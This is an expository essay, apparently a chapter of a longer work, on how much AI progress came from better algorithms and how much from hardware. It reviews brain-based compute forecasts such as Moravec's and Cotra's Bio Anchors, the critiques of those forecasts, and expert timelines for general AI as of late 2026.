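Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They took a small modern transformer and replaced components with older ones, including the method for adjusting parameters and the way the network represents word order. Most of the newer components had improved efficiency less than twofold. The separate gains, including the one from switching from the LSTM to the transformer, multiplied to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain.

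They then trained networks of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains grew with computation. Suppose the old method needs computation C to reach a certain error, while the new one needs only C/f(C). If the old method's reducible error falls in proportion to C^(−a), and the new one's falls faster, in proportion to C^(−b), the saving grows as

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b).

A transformer from 2017 and a modern one improved at almost the same rate, so the refinements made since then save a roughly constant proportion. The LSTM improved more slowly than either. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high error level and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Extended to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the measurements give these gains:

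| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 times | 100% |

The second change is the advice from Hoffmann's team to increase parameters and training text equally. It replaced OpenAI's earlier advice to put more of the computation into parameters, which worked about as well for small models but wasted computation on large ones. The benefit of both changes depends on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total.

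That percentage comes from a long extrapolation. The largest network in the experiments had about 1/2,400 as many parameters as Chinchilla, and a small error in the LSTM's rate of improvement would change the multipliers a lot. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in rates by 25% either way. Ho's total is 6.5 times theirs, and better data may explain part of the gap.

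If the results hold, how much progress came from ideas and how much from hardware depends on the size of the training run. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the new methods combined may reduce the computation needed by only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law gives in ten years. In the large run they reduce it by a factor of 3,360. The additional factor of 168 required both the ideas and the computation. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the apparent rate of progress depends on the baseline. As training runs get larger, the efficiency of recent transformers grows 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

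The transformer's advantage grew 63% a year while computation grew 4.1-fold a year, so the advantage grows roughly as C^0.35, where C is computation. If that continued, thirty years of Moore's law would make the advantage almost forty times as large without any further ideas. Hardware gains can therefore keep increasing the value of an old idea.

They also affect which ideas researchers notice. A method that looks mediocre in a small experiment may be the best one in a large training run, and a laboratory that can't afford the large run will discard it. But the table also gives sceptics some support, because almost three-quarters of the gain came from one change of design, and no trend line predicts when the next such change will come.

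Data may matter more than this account suggests. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using combinations of published methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, since prediction errors on different texts aren't comparable. They found that better text had made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a 60,000th of what Chinchilla used, so the study would have missed most of any benefit that appears only at scale. Still, much of the recent progress seems to have come from collecting and filtering text well, which takes ordinary engineering rather than a theory of intelligence.

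### Old methods on new machines, and the reverse

Another way to separate the two inputs is to change one and hold the other fixed. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a small network that LeCun's group had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits from postcodes. The original training took three days on a workstation. On Karpathy's laptop it took 90 seconds, and the error rate was about the same as in 1989 (4.1% compared with 5.0%, on substitute digits because the original set was lost). He then tried modern methods and more data:

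| Version | Errors on new digits |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods, 7,291 training images | 4.09% |
| 1989 methods, 50,000 training images | 2.74% |
| Modern methods, 7,291 training images | 1.59% |
| Modern methods, 50,000 training images | 1.25% |

The modern methods included shifting the images slightly to create extra examples, and switching off random parts of the network during training so that it could not rely too heavily on any one part. These methods removed about 60% of the errors but took almost four times as much computation, or twelve days on the 1989 workstation. So the old computer was fast enough for a much better program, as McCarthy maintained in his exchange with Moravec.

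But Karpathy already knew which changes to try. A researcher in 1989 would have had to find them by experiment, and a hundred runs of the original program would have taken ten months on the workstation and two and a half hours on the laptop. Karpathy also ran out of easy improvements fairly soon. He thought further gains would need a larger network, and therefore a faster computer.

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020), by Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider, compares the gains from twenty years of progress in algorithms and in hardware. A SAT solver looks for a way to meet a set of yes-or-no conditions all at once. For example, it can assign exams to rooms and times so that no student has two at the same time. The researchers ran twenty-year-old solvers on new computers and modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had helped at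 least as much as better hardware.

The study by Thompson and colleagues that closely linked computing power to chess ratings seems to show the opposite. They found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement across chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. However, they followed programs as they developed and did not swap old and new software. Their analysis therefore counts a new algorithm that became practical only on a faster machine towards computing power, while a contest between old and new solvers counts it towards software. This makes the two results compatible, but neither study measured how many of the new algorithms people would have found without the faster machines.

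### Computation that buys research labour

Until recently, computers could help researchers test ideas but could do little of the research themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how far that has changed inside the company. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

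The agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers humans central to AI development. These figures don't measure how often an agent has an original idea, but the recent proofs in mathematics suggest that AI can find new ideas when a computer can check them.

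In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, at the prices outside customers pay. In September, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work. In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the agents.

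This gives hardware a new way to contribute to ideas. If the price of computation fell by a factor of 1.5 a year, its long-run pace, $2,400 of agent work would cost about $42 ten years later. A laboratory could then buy far more of it for the same money. The premise that faster chips do not supply ideas is weaker if agents running on those chips can do some of the research.

Adding researchers doesn't bring proportionally more discoveries, though. Hernandez and Brown cite a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. AI research may also become harder as people use up the easier ideas.

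Forecasters express this with a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

Suppose the chips stay the same and AI agents do all the research. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do about twice as much research, which then produces r further doublings of efficiency. If r is 0.5, the first doubling leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two doublings. If r is above 1, each round brings more than the one before, and progress accelerates without new hardware, which people call a software intelligence explosion.

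Methods that work better at scale complicate the estimate of r. Past gains in efficiency came while training runs were growing, so some of them would have been smaller on a fixed number of chips. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the correction is probably small. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. To measure the gain at fixed compute, the company should run the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the new methods are really 2.5 times as efficient.

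The correction is modest because the company compares methods only a year apart. Gundlach and colleagues found such a large effect because they compared methods over a decade in which computation grew enormously. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress over short periods and asks them to publish the data, since outsiders can't check this.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In the simplified example, that would make r between 0.1 and 0.2, so agents would add at most a quarter of a doubling to each doubling from other sources. This is a good reason to doubt that software will take off by itself, but it matters less over thirty years of hardware gains. Cheaper chips would keep adding research labour from outside the feedback loop, even if each discovery required more labour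 than the last.

### Allen and Greaves against Kurzweil

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a well-known 2011 article in MIT Technology Review, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that research can't keep pace with chips. They accepted that hardware might keep improving exponentially, but argued that human-level AI also needed software to advance at that pace, which it had not done. They thought the software would require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. In their view, research on complex natural systems runs into a "complexity brake": every discovery shows how much more there is to explain, and scientists need ever more specialised knowledge to make progress. Neuroscience was their main example.

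Kurzweil replied in the same magazine a few days later. He argued that research can be predictable in aggregate even though no single discovery is, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. As an example of progress in software, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of only 1,000 in that improvement of about 43 million times, and better algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of 43,000.

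Kurzweil also thought Allen and Greaves had exaggerated the brain's complexity. The human genome, once compressed, takes up about 50 million bytes, and he attributed roughly half of that to the brain. Since this is far too little to specify every connection, he concluded that the brain must repeat a limited number of designs many times.

The evidence on software speed favours Kurzweil. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial programs doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, apart from any gain in hardware. This made them almost 700,000 times faster, compared with about 1,500 times for Moore's law. The head of a company that sells such programs designed the benchmark, so it may overstate the gains, but the results for image recognition and SAT solving also contradict the claim that software hardly improves.

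These examples do not answer the harder part of the objection. In each case, people sped up a program that could already do the job, whereas Allen and Greaves were asking about abilities that no program had. The genome argument is also weak, because a short recipe can be very hard to understand, and a brain gets much of its content from experience.

AI became much broader between 2011 and 2026, although neuroscientists did not produce the deep theory of thought that Allen and Greaves considered necessary. This damaged their argument in a way that neither side emphasised. Progress came from training large networks on text, which a complexity brake in neuroscience would not have stopped. This approach is closest to the third of Allen's routes, creating the software from scratch.

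### What researchers think about scaling

In the early 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of researchers doubted that scaling current approaches would be enough for general intelligence. They answered before AI made most of its gains in unfamiliar games and freelance work, so opinion may have changed since.

In a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thought the field was returning to research, now with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people, who can learn to drive in about ten hours. He expected a system that learns as well as a human to arrive in five to twenty years.

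Sutskever also doubted that finding the next idea requires the largest computers. AlexNet was trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. This is good evidence that small teams can still make discoveries, but those discoveries may still have depended on better hardware. Chips that a small team could afford in 2017 had more computing power than any supercomputer of 1997, and the transformer's full value became clear only when others trained much larger versions.

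LeCun argued throughout 2025 that scaling language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta at the end of that year to start a company that builds world models, systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions. One of his arguments is that text alone is too poor a source for understanding the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the child has received roughly 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

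The comparison counts bytes, not useful information, and most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. Children born blind also acquire common sense. Even so, the errors that leading models still make on easy visual questions fit LeCun's diagnosis better than the view that more text will fix everything. His alternative would also need plenty of computation, because video contains far more data than text.

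New data from OpenAI counts against the more specific belief that training on ever more text has stopped paying off. In November 2026 the company published the prediction errors of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed as rare evidence from a closed laboratory. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The average probability that a model gives to the correct token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

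Agents doing research could explain part of this acceleration, but there is a simpler explanation. gw (2026) writes in a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a large stock of unused computing power at the same time. If that is right, the jump came from both ideas and hardware, and a chart of prediction errors can't show how much each contributed. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

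## Forecasts that use the brain as a yardstick

Nobody has a trend line for new ideas, so some forecasters have tried to date general intelligence from computation alone. They use the brain as a yardstick because it is the only example anyone has of general intelligence. A brain-based forecast starts with an estimate of how much computation a brain does, extrapolates how much machines will do, and gives the year in which the two figures match. If matching a brain takes R operations a second, a machine at a given price now performs A, and that number grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

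years = ln(R/A) / ln(g).

This gives a date for the hardware. Forecasters have disagreed about how soon a generally intelligent program would follow.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec's 1976 estimate counted neurons. He later looked for a part of the brain whose job engineers had already programmed computers to do, and chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that picks out edges and movement. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, calculated as follows:

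1. The optic nerve has a million fibres, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina handles about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
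3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

The last step is the weakest, because it assumes that each cubic millimetre of brain does as much useful computation as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec also gave neuron counts of 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by neurons instead gives a ratio of only 1,000, which lowers the estimate to 10¹² instructions a second.

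Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. If so, their close match supported his estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, so he could have explained almost any result this way. The check also depended on Deep Blue's software, since a later program reached Kasparov's rating on a 1994 desktop processor with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power.

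Moravec's hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would reach it by 2030. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, passed 10¹⁵ operations a second, so $10 million bought roughly ten times the speed he had forecast. In his 1998 essay, he raised his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁴ and expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,600 graphics card that performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second.

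Moravec's prediction for AI itself is less clear. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, says Moravec forecast human-level AI in about 2010, and presents this as the first in a long line of failed brain-based forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) also gives 2010 as the date Moravec forecast in 1988. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that the passage in question is only about hardware. He thought Moravec had expected AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed Moravec's 1988 book and found a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038.

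Moravec expected programs to follow once the hardware was cheap. He argued that AI improves about as fast as researchers' computers do, and that faster computers change which methods researchers use. In the late 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed features. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He did not expect anyone to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". On this view, human-level AI would wait until a brain's worth of computation cost about $1,000.

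### Carlsmith's range

Joe Carlsmith, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, made a much more thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He compared several methods. One of them counts signals between neurons:

- A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other.
- The average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second.
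- Imitating the effect of one signal may take between 1 and 100 operations.

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The range depends heavily on the last item, because neuroscientists do not know how much of the chemistry inside a neuron affects what a person can do.

Another method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. A brain runs on about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations a second.

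Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gave a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. His estimate assumed the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create. He gave no date for general intelligence.

A leading AI chip now performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain. By that estimate, a data centre with 100,000 chips can do as much computation as 100,000 brains, yet no data centre does the work of 100,000 versatile employees. If Carlsmith's figure is roughly right, the hardware needed to run a general intelligence already exists, and something else is missing.

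### How far an error moves the date

Carlsmith's range covers a factor of 10,000, which sounds too wide to be of any use. Its effect on a forecast depends on how fast computation grows. If the true requirement is F times the estimate, the date moves by

years = ln(F) / ln(yearly growth).

At the pace of Moore's Law, computation grows by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, each year. A 10,000-fold error in the estimated computation needed then moves the forecast date by about 27 years (ln 10,000 / ln √2). If computation grows fivefold each year, the same error moves the date by less than six years (ln 10,000 / ln 5).

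| Error in the estimate | Doubling every two years | 3.6 times a year | 5 times a year | 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.6 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| 1,000 times | 20 years | 5.4 years | 4.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 27 years | 7.2 years | 5.7 years | 3.9 years |
| 1 trillion times | 80 years | 22 years | 17 years | 12 years |

Very rapid growth makes ignorance about the brain matter much less, but only while the growth lasts. Suppose computation grows fivefold a year for four years, until companies can't raise their spending any further, and then returns to Moore's pace. Computation grows 625-fold in the first four years. The remaining 16-fold growth takes another eight, so the 10,000-fold error shifts the forecast by twelve years instead of six.

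The formula also assumes that some finite amount of computation would be enough for general intelligence. If it needs an idea that nobody has had yet, F is effectively infinite for existing methods, and the formula can't give a date at any growth rate.

### Cotra on the cost of training

A brain and a neural network both have to learn before they can do an office job. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain-like system as well as run it. Her 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, forecast "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

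Most of her estimates start with a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They then multiply three numbers:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

The second number is how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Someone guessing the next word in a sentence gets feedback within a second, but someone running an advertising campaign may wait weeks. A network that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP a second and needs 10¹⁴ examples takes about 10³⁰ FLOP to train if each example lasts a second. If each lasts a thousand seconds (17 minutes), training takes 10³³ FLOP, and if each lasts a million seconds (12 days), it takes 10³⁶.

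Cotra didn't know which comparison with biology was right, so she gave each a weight:

| What training might require | Weight |
|---|---|
| As much computation as one brain does while growing up | 5% |
| A brain-sized network, with examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| A brain-sized network, with examples lasting hours or days | 30% |
| A brain-sized network, with examples lasting weeks or years | 15% |
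| A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| As much computation as all nervous systems did during evolution | 10% |
| More than any of these, or something computation can't supply | 10% |

The lowest estimate is 10²⁴ operations, the total for a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The highest is Cotra's estimate of about 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution. It comes almost entirely from nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that other animals add little to the total.

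She then estimated when a developer could afford each amount, given trends in computing prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. She gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a nearly 80% chance of arriving before the end of the century.

Moravec assumed that programmers would write the software once they had fast enough machines, whereas Cotra expected training to produce most of it, using the methods of 2020 and steady improvements to them. She thought a developer who could afford the training run would probably get transformative AI soon afterwards. This directly answers the claim that hardware does not supply ideas, but only if existing kinds of learning can produce transformative AI with a feasible amount of computation. In the last row of the table, she allows for the chance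 that they can't.

Her lowest estimate already looks wrong. Training GPT-4 took more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over twenty times as much as a brain uses in 32 years, but the model scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of ten human abilities. Current training methods therefore seem to use computation less efficiently than a growing child does, or to lack something that more computation alone won't provide.

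### What happened to Cotra's forecast

In February 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reviewed how the forecast had done. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a report card that John Crox had compiled in 2025 for a related model by Tom Davidson. Davidson had added the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Crox compared the growth rates in these models with data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing:

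| Growth each year | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the trend towards longer training runs, but about three-quarters of the shortfall in their forecasts, on a logarithmic scale, came from underestimating algorithmic progress.

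Cotra had said that she spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold gain each year. She assumed slower progress than that because she reasoned that researchers could work directly on a simple benchmark such as AlexNet's, but not on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative system that did not exist yet.

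Her adjustment went in the wrong direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research showed that measured progress can vary tenfold between hard tasks and easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Even without the adjustment, the AlexNet figure would have been well short of 3.0.

Small differences in the yearly growth rate add up when the gap in compute is this large. In 2020 the largest language model, GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs a trillion times as much, effective compute would reach that level in about 2042 if it grows 3.6-fold a year, or about 2032 if it grows 10.7-fold. Cotra's median forecast was later than both dates because she expected spending to slow down.

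When Crox put the new data into Davidson's model, the date for automating the whole economy moved to about 2030. The faster growth alone moved the model's central date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He admitted that this percentage is hard to establish, and the date depends heavily on it.

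The 10.7 figure is also less reliable than it looks. If gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of the threefold yearly gain would disappear once companies stopped making their training runs larger.

Scott Alexander concluded on Astral Codex Ten that Cotra had the right kind of model and one badly wrong input. The odd comparisons with worms and genomes mattered little, since the extremes roughly cancel out. The forecast would barely have changed if Cotra had considered only a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. Alexander was unsure whether this reflected good judgement or luck. The early evidence did count against the extremes, because the models of early 2026 could do most tasks that take a person a few seconds without being generally intelligent, and few human jobs need a single plan that lasts for years.

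Cotra was also too confident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. This was because she treated algorithmic progress and the price of computation as single fixed numbers, which left her uncertainty about them out of the final result. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed this out a few years earlier.

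All these checks concern the model's inputs. Nobody can yet check its central assumption, that some particular amount of training would produce general intelligence. The corrected date agrees with what many people in the field expected in early 2026, but they were looking at the same trends.

### Whether brains and machines are comparable

Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to forecast general intelligence by comparing computers with the brain, and he presented his objection as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters from 1988 onwards. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. Power consumption is a similarly poor guide, since a brain runs on 20 watts and nobody expects general intelligence to arrive when computers do too.

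In his view the brain provides only one data point, the amount of computation evolution needed using its own methods. The amount engineers need depends on what they know, and it falls as they learn more. General intelligence arrives when the rising supply of computation meets that falling requirement. Forecasters can plot the supply, but they can't find the requirement by studying the retina. He compared them to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is good there.

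Yudkowsky was confident that general intelligence could require less computation than a brain uses. Neurons are noisy, and they spend so much energy pumping ions back and forth that, by his figures, the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows at its temperature. But he also thought early systems could need more computation than a brain, and he saw no way to tell which was more likely.

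The imaginary Moravec in the dialogue gives two replies. The first is that evolution is blind, so once engineers have as much computation as evolution used, they shouldn't find it very hard to arrange that computation properly. The second is that even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, that is only ten years of Moore's law. This assumes that computers double in power every year. If they double every two years, the delay would be twenty years.

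Yudkowsky answered the first forecast by arguing that, by the same reasoning, the supercomputers of the time should have matched the agility and eyesight of spiders, and they did not. This is a strong point against Moravec, because a spider's nervous system is tiny. It is weaker against Cotra, because even if computers are powerful enough to run a spider's brain, someone may not have paid to train one.

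Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the essay, defended the attention to hardware on different grounds. Computation had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. He therefore thought hardware explained more of the progress. He also credited it with much of the progress in software, because faster machines let researchers run more experiments and made new methods worthwhile. A forecaster should use every input, but computation deserves the most attention because it has changed the most.

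Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, doubted that this justified Cotra's model. She argued that no realistic amount of extra computation would make a 1960s chatbot compete with GPT-3, so the effect of computation must depend on the method. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that every method has a range within which more computation helps, and that researchers regularly find new methods that extend the range. Kosoy asked why such a trend should stay smooth when a completely different method replaces the old one.

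Cotra's model depends only on a steady relation between effective compute and ability, not on whether brains resemble computers. It uses the brain as a reference point on the compute scale. Yudkowsky expected new methods that would break the relation. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that none had appeared by early 2026. The biggest change was models that reason at length before answering, which he considered too small to count.

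Yudkowsky was nevertheless right that 2050 was too late. He had argued that if existing methods were going to take that long, people would find better ones first. Existing methods then improved faster than Cotra had assumed, so that claim was never tested.

### Whether the forecast only restates Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue. If it continues for long enough, developers will eventually have enough computation for anything, even rerunning evolution. On this view, the careful work on neurons and genomes only changes the estimate of how long that will take.

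Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first, and that working out a date from them is still useful. This is fair, but a meteor is very unlikely, whereas chip progress has already slowed. A better answer is that Moore's law has mattered less than either side expected. Most of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from higher spending, and better algorithms added almost as much again.

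The objection is stronger for the next thirty years. Companies can't multiply their spending for much longer, so a forecast that hasn't come true by the early 2030s will depend increasingly on better chips and algorithms. If effective compute had to grow by another factor of 10,000 after that, chips improving at Moore's pace would take 27 years to supply it. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the combined growth would be 4.2-fold a year, and it would take just over six years.

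Nostalgebraist also noticed, almost in passing, that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress had little support. He complained that she had spent her time on the wrong parts of the model. This turned out to be the most useful criticism anyone made of the model.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Most forecasters no longer rely on the brain, because they now have capable AI systems to measure. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, extrapolates from how much AI speeds up the work of AI companies. Its dates had moved only slightly in August 2026, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), but they moved a great deal three months later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments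 deliberately slow development. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Lifland and colleagues' main evidence came from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance by November.

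They then extended the trend in several ways. Continuing the recent pace in a straight line gave a date in the second half of 2027 for an AI that could replace the best researchers. Using employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

These dates are close together, but they rest on closely related evidence. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. At the low end, the part due to AI would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7. A forecast that changes this much because of one estimate could change back just as quickly.

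Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expects general intelligence soon. He has publicly given about even odds that "minimal AGI", an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, will exist by 2028. His forecasts have been fairly consistent. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that in about 2000 he used estimates of the brain's computation to predict general intelligence in the late 2020s. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis expects general intelligence within two to three years.

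Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have been the field's best-known advocates of longer forecasts. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, Erdil predicted that remote work would be fully automated around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this about five years sooner. They thought AI still lacked several important abilities, and that developers would need much more computation and data to obtain them. Erdil has since moved to Google DeepMind and shortened his forecast somewhat. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040.

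Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, because automating the whole economy takes robots and factories as well as software. But the two camps also disagree when they forecast the same event. In the November conversation with Patel, Erdil put the chance of AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

Erdil traced their disagreement to whether AI can improve itself very far on a fixed stock of chips and data. Kokotajlo expects AI research to become fully automatic soon, and progress to accelerate so much that present weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of training data, disappear quickly. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak, and gives a 10% to 20% chance that such a feedback loop will run for many orders of magnitude within three years. In the earlier example, Kokotajlo would expect each doubling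 of efficiency to produce at least one more, while Erdil would expect the doublings to stop eventually unless somebody keeps adding hardware and data.

If Kokotajlo is right, the chips that companies already have or will install by 2028 are enough for full automation, and cheaper ones in the 2040s will arrive too late to affect the date. If Erdil is right, full automation has to wait for more computation and more real-world experience, and the long-run price of chips matters again.

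Recent forecasting records favour earlier dates, though not necessarily the earliest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that experts with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting were among those who underestimated AI most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

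Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that year to bring AI that can beat any game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Events over the next year should show which position is more accurate.

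## What is known about how brains form memories

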